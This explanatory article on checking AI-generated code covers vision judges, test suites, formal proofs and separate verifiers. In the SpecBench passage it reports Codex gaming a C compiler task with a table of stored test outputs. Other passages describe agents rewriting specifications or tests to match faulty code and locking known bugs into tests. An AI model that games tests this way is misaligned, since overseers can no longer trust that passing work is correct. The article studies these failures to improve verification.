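| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 72% |
| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 43% |

Claude found the most text faults, but it also flagged most correct screens, so a loop that ran until Claude found no faults would keep revising finished pages. ProofJudge, a small model the researchers trained for this task, rarely raises false alarms, but it found only 25% of the elements that did not match the style of their page, compared with 41% for Gemini. One researcher checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 wrong labels, but removing them hardly changed the results.

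The best models in DiffSpot mostly missed changes between two nearly identical pictures and seldom invented them. A vision model in a loop usually has only one picture and a written request. When current models have one picture and no target to compare it with, they both miss problems and invent them.

These models are generally weak at visual perception. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on visual reasoning tasks and attributed 53% to perception and 5% to abstract reasoning. These shares depend on which questions the researchers chose, but both suggest that a judge that reasons well can still misread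 a picture.

Vision models also share mistakes, like the judges in Iyengar's experiments. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of 2,876 visual questions in each of three runs, including 62% of the counting questions. The researchers have since added GPT-6 Astra, which may have answered some of these questions correctly.

Sun and colleagues also measured how a judge's mistakes affect the repairs. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and screenshots of 125 pages. Forty were correct, and each of the other 85 had one element whose corners, colour or surface did not match the rest. When they told the model only to fix whatever did not match, it repaired 95% of the faults but changed 12% of the correct pages. When they pointed out the true fault, it again repaired 95% and left every correct page alone.

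They then gave the builder Gemini's findings, with instructions to fix the reported problems that were real and change nothing else. The repair rate fell to 55%, and the builder changed 15% of the correct pages. With ProofJudge's findings, it changed no correct pages, but the repair rate was only 25%. The builder repaired more of these small faults without either judge's findings, because a report about the wrong element kept it from repairing the faulty one.

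## When the check itself is wrong: test suites and formal specifications

Unlike a vision model, a test suite normally gives the same verdict every time it checks the same code. That verdict can still be wrong, because somebody had to choose the inputs and the expected results.

The bill-splitter can illustrate three faults in test suites. A suite is too weak if it accepts wrong code, as the two tests with 900 and 1,000 cents did. A suite is over-demanding if it requires something that isn't in the specification. For instance, if it required a function named `spread_remainder`, a correct program that used another name would fail. A suite contradicts the specification if it requires something the specification rules out, like the test that gave the extra cent to the last person.

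Weak test suites raise b, the chance of accepting wrong code, while over-demanding and contradictory suites lower a, the chance of accepting correct code. A builder can satisfy the over-demanding suite and still follow the specification by adding a function with the required name, but no program can satisfy both the contradictory suite and the specification. When the two conflict, agents often satisfy the tests.

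### Wrong programs that official tests accepted

Even respected test suites can accept wrong programs. In 2023, the EvalPlus project found that HumanEval's original tests had done so. The project produced HumanEval+, which Stroebl and colleagues used to recheck accepted programs.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) examined the official tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site. The study used up to 200 accepted C++ programs for each of 106 problems, 20,375 in total, all written by people. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, received the text of each problem and one correct solution, and wrote up to 50 inputs meant to break wrong programs. It did not see the official tests or the programs being audited.

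When a program fails on one of these inputs, the agent's test may be at fault instead of the program. To certify a counterexample, the researchers had to show that the problem allowed the input and that the expected output was right. They checked the input against the problem's rules with a separate program that a model wrote from the problem text alone. If the bill-splitter's specification required at least one person, a crash on a bill for zero people would not count as a bug. To check the expected output, they compared the outputs of eight accepted solutions and resolved disagreements with slow but simple programs that try every possibility. They also reran each failing program to confirm that the failure was repeatable.

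Codex's tests flagged 729 programs with reproducible failures. The researchers withdrew 125 of these flags because most of a larger sample of accepted programs agreed with the flagged program rather than the eight solutions. All but two of the 125 were for a single problem. Another 15 flags came from harmless differences in decimal rounding. This left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of those audited, across 74 problems.

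The true number is higher, because a wrong program counts only if one of at most 50 inputs triggers its fault. The researchers also left out programs that were merely too slow, and they did not look for another input when a failing one turned out to be forbidden. Four other agents did the same job. Each of the five found 514 to 597 wrong programs, and together they found 906, or 4.4% of those audited. The most successful agent missed about a third of these, so a sixth would probably find more.

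Across the five agents, the check on forbidden inputs removed 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problem ruled out, leaving 906. Without such a check, an agent can easily write tests that demand more than the problem requires.

AtCoder's tests were still slightly better than any agent's. Of the programs that AtCoder had rejected, its tests caught 93.6% in a rerun, and the agents' suites caught between 91.9% and 93.2%. The agents' tests are therefore more useful as an addition to a good suite than as a replacement.

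In a second experiment, several models wrote programs for 41 recent problems from Codeforces, another contest site. Of these programs, 596 passed all the sample tests printed with the problems, but at least 63 of the 596 (10.6%) were wrong. A builder that has only a few examples to test against can accept wrong programs in the same way.

The expected outputs in this experiment came from accepted human solutions. To audit them, the researchers had a panel of model-written programs vote on each one. For 15 of 1,795 inputs, a wrong answer got more votes than the correct one, so a vote among models would have been less reliable than the human solutions on those inputs. A newly invented application, such as Anthropic's game maker, has no human solutions to check against.

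### Tests that demand more than the task says

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests from the developers' own fix. Engineers reviewed the tasks in 2024 to remove unfair ones, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many remained.

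The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made correct solutions fail. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. In 18.8%, they checked functions that were not mentioned in the task, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

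In a task from the code checker pylint, for example, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The task never mentions this name, so a valid solution that does not use it fails before any test runs. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover all three problems that the developers fixed, but the task describes only one of them.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose tasks that a model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. Even if every other task were sound, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would then score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

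Some models passed flawed tasks, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter named `edit_only` that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorized the name from the project's release notes. A model can therefore pass an over-demanding test because it has memorized the original code.

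In a loop, an over-demanding test does less harm if the builder can see why it failed. If an error message shows that `get_annotation` is missing, the builder can add the function in the next round. If the harness hides the tests and reports only a failure, the builder has to guess why. Hiding the acceptance criteria, as StrongDM does, therefore makes cheating harder but also makes an over-demanding test harder to satisfy.

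### Features that work alone but not together

A builder that repairs its code until the visible tests pass can leave faults wherever those tests are weak. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programming tasks, each with a reference program. The reference programs ranged from about 1,500 lines for one that reads a common data format to 110,000 for the core of an operating system.

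The agents received a specification and an average of 59 visible tests per task, each covering one feature. About 93 held-out tests per task combined those features. For a database, the visible tests checked separately whether it could join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test could require all three in one query. The reference programs passed both sets, and the specification required everything the held-out tests checked.

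Zhao and colleagues defined the gap as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had average gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the harness organized its attempts. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join.

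The gap grew with the length of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. In their data, the largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some long programs had small gaps.

They attribute the growth in the gap to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 form 4,950. But the longer tasks also had fewer visible tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 53 visible tests, and those over 25,000 lines averaged 54, although their reference programs were about nine times as long. The experiment therefore can't show how much the gap would grow if longer programs had more visible tests.

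Zhao and colleagues describe the gap as a measure of "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a test without achieving its purpose. They found one blatant case, in which Codex was asked for a C compiler and produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the harness selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

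Such deliberate cheating was rare, and an imperfect program written without cheating can also have a gap. Suppose each feature of a program works in 90% of situations, independently of the others. Tests of single features pass 90% of the time, but tests that need three features pass only 73%, a gap of 17 points. A small gap doesn't always mean the program works, because a program that fails nearly every test also has one.

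Longer runs did not reliably close the gap. Adding tests of combined features to the visible set reduced the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so agents released since this study may do better.

Zhao and colleagues also tested CCC, the compiler that Carlini's agents built. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests. Nearly all of its roughly 50 held-out failures came from the 61 tests with invalid programs, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. Chips and Cheese found the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues say CCC's builders relied on a test suite that contained only valid programs.

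### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal verification avoids the problem of choosing test inputs. Somebody writes a formal specification in a precise logical language, with preconditions that describe the permitted inputs and postconditions that describe what must be true of the result. An agent then writes the code and a proof that the code satisfies the specification. If a program called a proof checker accepts the proof, the code satisfies the specification for every permitted input, including ones nobody thought to test.

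Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proof checking suits language models well. If a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that is itself verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get through. But a valid proof does not show that the formal statement describes what the user wanted.

Suppose the statement for the bill-splitter requires only that the shares add up to the total. The program that returns 335, 333 and 333 for 1,001 cents satisfies this for every bill, and the checker correctly accepts it. A second condition, that no two shares differ by more than one cent, rules out this program but still permits 333, 334 and 334. A third condition, that no share is larger than the one before it, leaves exactly one answer for each bill.

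A precondition can also be wrong. If the statement covers only totals that divide evenly, the builder's first program also passes, even though it lost a cent on the 1,000-cent bill. The proof is valid, but it covers none of the bills on which the program fails.

### Proofs that 123 libraries do not crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by feeding open-source software large numbers of generated inputs. A proof checker can process all 180 million lines of proof, which are too many for a person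 to read.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes Claude's proofs about entry points, the places where tests pass inputs to a library. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program exits normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own assertions. OSS-Fuzz can try only a sample of these inputs. The proofs cover the compiled code, so they would expose a crash caused by a compiler error, which a proof about the source code could miss.

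The requirement not to crash is the same for every library, so nobody has to describe what each library is for. This makes the requirement harder to state incorrectly, but it doesn't cover whether the results are correct. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would meet the requirement, and so would the wrong bill-splitter. The proofs also don't cover larger inputs or any part of a library that the 239 entry points never use.

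They also assume a particular model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. If the model differs from a real machine, the library may crash on that machine despite the proof, just as StrongDM's software could fail if Okta behaved differently from the copy of it. The guarantee does not cover versions of the library compiled for other types of processor.

A claim that software is "formally verified" may cover even less. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a system whose developers had announced a project to verify all its core components of one kind. The project established strong security properties for certain parts, but the system still had a bug.

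Sometimes the proof is about a translation of the software rather than the software itself. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 translated one of Anthropic's programming kits into Lean, a language for checked proofs, which led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who write for a verification company, consider this a good way to find bugs. But if the translation leaves out a fault in the original, a proof about the translation will not reveal it.

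### When a model writes the formal statement

Agents can already write and formally verify software themselves. According to kirancodes, ten agents built and verified their own version of zlib, a widely used compression library. In a fully automatic loop, a model also has to write the formal statement of what the program should do, and that statement may be too weak or exclude inputs the program should handle.

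*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a weak postcondition that GPT-5.3-Codex wrote for a task about forming pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than one. The postcondition required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it permits 3 and 6. In *VERINA* (2025), a model wrote a precondition that required a number to be smaller than the count of distinct items in a list, although the task also allowed it to be equal. A proof that relies on this precondition would not cover the case where they are equal.

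*Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a case where the checker accepted a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters, even though its specification had two faults. The specification required only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it allowed "a" to become "Q". It also excluded valid inputs such as "+".

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such statements let wrong software pass. The study used 500 correct and 903 wrong C programs that people had written for programming contests. Each of three language models received the task and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a formal statement for an automatic proof tool. A faithful statement should make the proof fail if the program is wrong. For each model, Wang and colleagues could classify the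 statement as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

Many of the other statements failed for unrelated reasons, such as incorrect syntax, so the tool rejected most of the wrong programs anyway. But it also rejected most of the correct ones. Their counts give a and b for each model, and the earlier formula then gives the share of accepted programs that would be wrong:

| Model writing the statement | Correct programs accepted (a) | Wrong programs accepted (b) | Wrong share if 60% of attempts are correct | Wrong share if 10% are correct |
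|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 9% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 30% | 85% |

The test suite in the earlier example accepted 95% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, so wrong programs made up 12% of the accepted programs in one case and 65% in the other. With GPT-5.5's statements, the proof tool accepts far fewer wrong programs, but it also accepts so few correct ones that these percentages are only slightly lower. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and allowed 30 seconds for each proof, so a current agent with more time would probably do better.

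For all three models, most of the wrong programs that passed had a statement that described what the program did instead of what the task required. For GPT-5.5, this was true of 27 out of 33. In one example from the study, a correct program counted the cells in a growing diamond pattern by returning 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it wrote that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, and the tool proved this at once. If the program had wrongly added 2 instead of 1, a statement copied from it would also have passed.

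When GPT-5.5 also saw the task, its statement defined the count step by step, as the task did. This definition was independent of the program's formula, but the tool could not complete the proof. A loop that rewrites the statement until the proof succeeds would therefore tend to end with the copied formula. Similarly, StrongDM's agents could either repair the code or change the test.

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model interpret the task before it saw the code. A model acting as judge could also end the repairs while the proof was still failing. Across the three models, the share of wrong programs with a faithful statement rose from 25% to 29%.

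*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a high acceptance rate can mean little. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof tool. The tool accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the HumanEval problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the tool checked properties such as whether the program finishes, but not whether it returns the right answer. Vempaty and colleagues blame how people report such results, because the original experiment never asked for postconditions.

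The paper's own system requires every program to have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification, but 11.5% of the proved programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. If those tests were correct, these are the shares of proved programs that still contained errors. The paper gives an example of a weak specification for a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result not be negative, a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

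Models can do much better under other conditions. According to a summary on ScienceToStartup, Claude Code, working as an agent, wrote "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of problems, and 81.3% also passed a stricter automatic comparison.

Ordinary tests can reveal that a specification is too weak before anyone relies on the proof. When Dafny's verifier checks a test, it uses the function's postconditions and ignores its code. For example, a test might require a 1,001-cent bill to be split among three people as 334, 334 and 333 cents. If the only postcondition is that the shares add up to the total, the verifier cannot prove this result, because 335, 333 and 333 also add up to 1,001. The test therefore fails even if the code is correct, which shows that the specification is too weak.

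*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used this method on 110 Dafny programs, with Claude Opus 4.5 writing the statements. The tests exposed wrong postconditions that the tool had accepted together with the code. The researchers also added tests that should fail, one at a time, and asked for a new statement whenever the tool accepted one of these tests. This corrected the statements for all four programs they tried it on. The method still needs tests with correct expected results, and a statement that is wrong only for untested inputs will pass.

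## Tests written by the builder compared with tests written by a separate verifier

Every test needs an expected result. In many loops the builder works out that result for its own code, so the test can contain the same mistake as the code.

Suppose the bill-splitter's builder reads "leftover cents go to people one at a time, starting with the first person" to mean that the first person pays them all. Its code then splits 1,001 cents among three people as 335, 333 and 333. The builder also writes a test for this bill and works out the expected shares from the same reading, so the test passes even though the correct shares are 334, 334 and 333.

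If the builder misreads the specification and bases both the code and every expected test result on that misreading, more self-tests don't help. For example, the code splits 1,002 cents among four people into 252, 250, 250 and 250, and the test expects those amounts instead of the correct 251, 251, 250 and 250. The tests can run every line of the code and all pass despite this shared misreading.

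If the builder misreads a sentence in the specification, a separate verifier that reads it correctly writes a test that the builder's code fails, and the builder then has to look at the specification again. But the verifier can make the same mistake, either because it has seen the builder's code or because the sentence misleads both.

### How often code and tests share an error

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) looked for errors that an agent's tests shared with its code. The agents wrote programs for 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. They could run and revise their programs before submitting them. The researchers examined 249 runs in which the submitted program was wrong and found a shared error in 28.5% of them.

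Two other weaknesses were more common. In 73.1% of the runs the tests covered too little, and in 70.3% the agent relied on generic consistency checks, like checking only that the shares of a bill add up to the total. One run could have several weaknesses. The percentages are approximate because language models classified the runs, using categories that the researchers had developed by reading runs themselves.

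In *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent wrote tests for a missing function before it wrote the function. It could then revise the code, the tests or both for up to ten rounds. The researchers evaluated this method on 455 functions from eight Python projects, using the projects' own tests as held-out tests. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of the three models, 90.8% of the functions passed the held-out tests.

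Most of the functions that failed the held-out tests had passed the agent's own tests. This is partly to be expected, because the loop keeps repairing code that fails those tests. More than nine out of ten of DeepSeek's functions were right, so this doesn't mean that most passes were wrong. To find out why the agent's tests had missed the errors, Yu and colleagues ran them on correct versions of the functions. Some of the correct versions passed, so those test suites were merely too weak. Others failed, so those suites had accepted the wrong function and rejected the right one, like the test that expects 335, 333 and 333.

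Allowing the agent to revise its tests still improved the code. When the researchers froze the tests after the first draft, DeepSeek's success rate fell from 90.8% to 79.6%. The agent sometimes changed correct code to fit an incorrect test, or dropped a valid test to fit incorrect code, but this happened in fewer than 10% of the failures.

### Writing the tests before or after the code

TDD-Agent wrote its tests before the code, but many builders write the code first and can see it when they write the tests. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt tasks from three sets of Python problems, and collected the incorrect programs. For each task they kept the one that failed the fewest official tests, excluding any that failed more than half.

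The models then wrote tests both in a conversation where the wrong program appeared as their own earlier answer and in a new conversation that showed only the task. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one. The models detected about 14% of the faults with the faulty code in the conversation and 25% with the task alone. All five models did better with the task alone, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

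These rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that are hard to detect. A model can also misread the same task again in a new conversation, and tests written in one still missed three quarters of the faults.

In new conversations, adding the faulty code to the task lowered detection by 13 points on average. Giving the model only the code lowered it by just two more points, so a model that could see the code apparently based its tests mostly on that. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not fix the problem. Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they ran explained the difference. Tests written from the task alone detected more faults, even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. This suggests that the difference was in the tests' expected results, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check those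 directly.

Newer models also copy faults from code into tests. Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the tests from existing open-source projects and had agents write new ones. In 75 of the 675 runs they examined (11.1%), Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol kept a flawed expected result. In some of these runs, the agent had recognized that the program's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that required it, so the test will fail if somebody fixes the bug.

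### When separate programmers make the same mistake

A separate verifier is most useful when it catches faults that the builder's tests miss. Suppose the builder's tests miss 20% of all faults, and so do the verifier's. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faults escape both. If both miss exactly the same faults, the verifier's tests catch nothing new and 20% of faults remain undetected.

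Two checkers that each miss 20% of faults can together miss more than 4% (0.2²), even if neither influences the other, because some faults are hard for any checker to find. Suppose each misses 5% of the easier half of the faults and 35% of the harder half. That averages to 20% each, but together they miss (0.05² + 0.35²)/2, or about 6.3%.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. Engineers had proposed running several separately written programs in critical systems and taking the majority answer. This works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification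 and did not discuss it with each other.

Each program first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 126 times.

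Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different result when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They concluded that several programs can still be more reliable than one, but not as reliable as they would be if their failures were independent.

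A test's expected result is also an answer worked out separately. If the person writing the test forgets the 180-degree case too, the faulty program passes the test.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

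Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, and a verifier that made the same mistake would expect that answer.

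### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April tested separate verifiers directly. Their study starts from four gaps between what people want and what running software does:

- The requirement gap lies between people's needs and the specification. For example, the restaurant wants to divide the tip as well, but nobody wrote that down.
- The conformance gap lies between the specification and the program, as when the program returns 335, 333 and 333.
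- The evaluation gap lies between the specification and the tests that the builder can see, as when those tests use only 900 and 1,000 cents.
- The model gap lies between the assumed and the actual surroundings. The specification might assume that totals arrive in cents when the restaurant's till sends dollars.

A verifier that compares the program with the specification can close only the conformance gap. Hiding the verifier's tests from the builder addresses the evaluation gap. For the other two gaps, Sion and April rely on people to approve the list of things to demonstrate and on experience from real use, but the experiment included neither.

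The verifier works in two phases. In Phase A it sees the specification and the name of the component, but not the code, and it writes tests that nobody may change afterwards. In Phase B it reads the code and adds more tests. It also receives up to six mutants that its tests have not yet caught. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small deliberate change. When a test fails, the builder learns which input failed, what happened and which requirement the program broke, but never sees the test.

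The researchers registered their methods and two hypotheses before the main runs. They used three small Python services, each with ten requirements, and planted 46 faults in correct reference versions. They wrote the first service, which handles documents and payments (14 faults). Two models that played no other part in the experiment wrote the others, a room-booking service (17 faults) and an equipment-loan service (15 faults). Every fault was a single local change that passed the tests the builder could see but failed a hidden suite.

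Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The researchers compared those tests with the tests from four kinds of verifier, each of which started with an empty conversation:

| Who wrote the tests | What the test writer saw | Planted faults detected | Mistaken tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, Phase A only | Specification | 90.6% | 1.9% |
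| Same model, Phase B only | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, both phases | Specification, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | Specification, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The same-model verifier with both phases missed less than a third as many faults as the builder's tests. It detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often. All the improvement came from the first two services. On the loan service, the builder and the same-model verifiers all detected the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

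One of the faults concerned repeated payments. If a customer's connection drops and the app sends a payment again, the service recognizes the repeat by a key tied to the user. The faulty version tied the key to the sign-in session instead, so it could charge a customer again if the app resent the payment after a new sign-in. The builder had written this part correctly, but its tests didn't cover it. They missed this fault and a similar one in all ten cases (two faults in each of five runs), while the two-phase same-model verifier detected them in six.

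The published figures also show that nearly all the cases the two-phase same-model verifier missed were ones the builder's tests had missed too. Counting each of the 46 faults once per run gives 230 cases. The builder's tests missed 34 of them and the verifier missed 10. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed only one or two of the same cases. They both missed at least nine: the loan fault in five runs, and the other four cases of the two faults just described. Starting fresh with the same model still caught about 25 of the 34 cases that the builder's tests missed.

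Phase B alone detected more faults than Phase A alone, even though Konstantinou and colleagues found that seeing the code makes tests worse. Their models saw faulty code, whereas every program that Sion and April's builder produced was correct. Copying expected results from correct code does no harm. Writing the Phase A tests first could matter much more if the builder misreads the specification.

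Phase A also helped reveal unclear points in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. The same-model verifiers that began with the specification often asked about two of them, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The builder, the verifier that began with the code, and GPT-5.5 never raised these points. A person can answer such a question before the builder and the verifier make the same guess.

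### Correct programs that the verifier blocked

The separate verifiers also caused false rejections. In the condition with both phases and the same model, requiring every test to pass would have blocked correct programs in 8 of the 15 runs. The harness defect that made valid tests fail had initially raised this count to 14. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the harness first counted as invalid.

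Two runs remained blocked after the removal of every test that failed on the reference program. In both, tests required the service to accept passwords containing characters that a computer cannot encode. The specification did not say whether the service should accept them, but the reference program happened to, so running the tests against it did not reveal that they demanded too much. The builder's own tests blocked no runs, because the builder had kept working until its program passed them.

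GPT-5.5's tests also blocked no programs once the harness ran the tests properly, even though 2.3% of them were mistaken when judged against the reference. A mistaken test blocks a program only if the program's behavior differs from the test's expected result. Where the specification left the behavior open, the builder may have made the same choice as GPT-5.5.

Every final program was correct, even though the builder's tests were incomplete, so the experiment could measure the downside of blocking but not how many wrong programs the verifiers would have stopped. It also included no cases where the builder and verifier misread the requirements in the same way. A planted one-line fault may be easier or harder to detect than an agent's own mistake, and larger services would have more places where tests could miss a fault.

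Hamdi and colleagues tried separate agents on tasks where builders did fail. When one agent wrote the code and another tested it, the estimated chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with at most 78.8% for any arrangement with a single agent. The chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed was 97.6%, only slightly above the 96.5% that Claude Opus 5 reached alone, so the separate tester mainly made success more consistent. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, and it is based on five attempts at each of 17 tasks.

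### Does a verifier from another company help?

Sion and April found no benefit from using a different model as the verifier, even though two copies of one model may tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5.5 detected 13 of the 46 faults less often than the same-model verifier did, and none more often. But GPT-5.5 may be weaker at writing these tests, and it used about 70,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier. Comparing one pair of models cannot separate the effect of a different provider from the effect of a less capable or less thorough verifier.

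Research on separately written programs gives more support for mixing models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. Overall, groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five achieved 44%. Groups drawn from different models achieved more of it than groups from a single model, which achieved less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request. But when the researchers read the faulty programs, they found that even those that failed on different tests often had the same underlying mistake.

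The missile-interceptor experiment also showed a partial benefit from using different agent programs, such as Claude Code and Codex. Among pairs of faulty programs written with the same agent program, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) when the agent programs differed.

Ron and colleagues still consider voting useful, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that fall came from outvoting one program that accounted for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting also could not remove the shared geometric mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

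These experiments may understate what a second model can do as a verifier. They count two programs as failing together even if the programs give different wrong answers. In a build-and-test loop, a test would fail if the builder's code and the verifier's expected answer were wrong in different ways, and the agents could then find the error. A verifier also doesn't need a majority, since one valid failing test is enough to send the code back.

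In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), mixing models also increased the number of errors found in reviews of finished work. One review by the model that had written the material and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer.

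A different model is worth using as the verifier only if it catches more of the faults missed by the builder's tests than the same model would. Suppose the builder's tests miss 20% of faults and a same-model verifier catches half of those, leaving 10% of all faults undetected. If a different model also missed 20% of faults overall, but its misses were independent of the builder's, only 4% would remain undetected. If it instead missed three quarters of the faults that the builder's tests missed, 15% would remain undetected, and the same-model verifier would be the better choice.

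A model's skill at programming is a poor guide to how well it writes tests. In another part of their study, Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write programs and tests without running them. They counted a test as successful if it accepted a correct program and rejected known faulty ones. The model that wrote the best programs succeeded with only 49.9% of its tests, while the best test writer reached 82.6%. A team can compare possible verifiers by planting faults in a correct program, as Sion and April did, and counting how many each verifier catches that the builder's tests miss.

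## What a passing self-test predicted across 73 evolving features

Sion and April's builder made no mistakes of its own, but agents working on larger software make enough mistakes to measure how often the code is right when the agent's tests pass. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ten agents. Researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong published the benchmark in October 2026. It contains 73 features that open-source developers had extended step by step.

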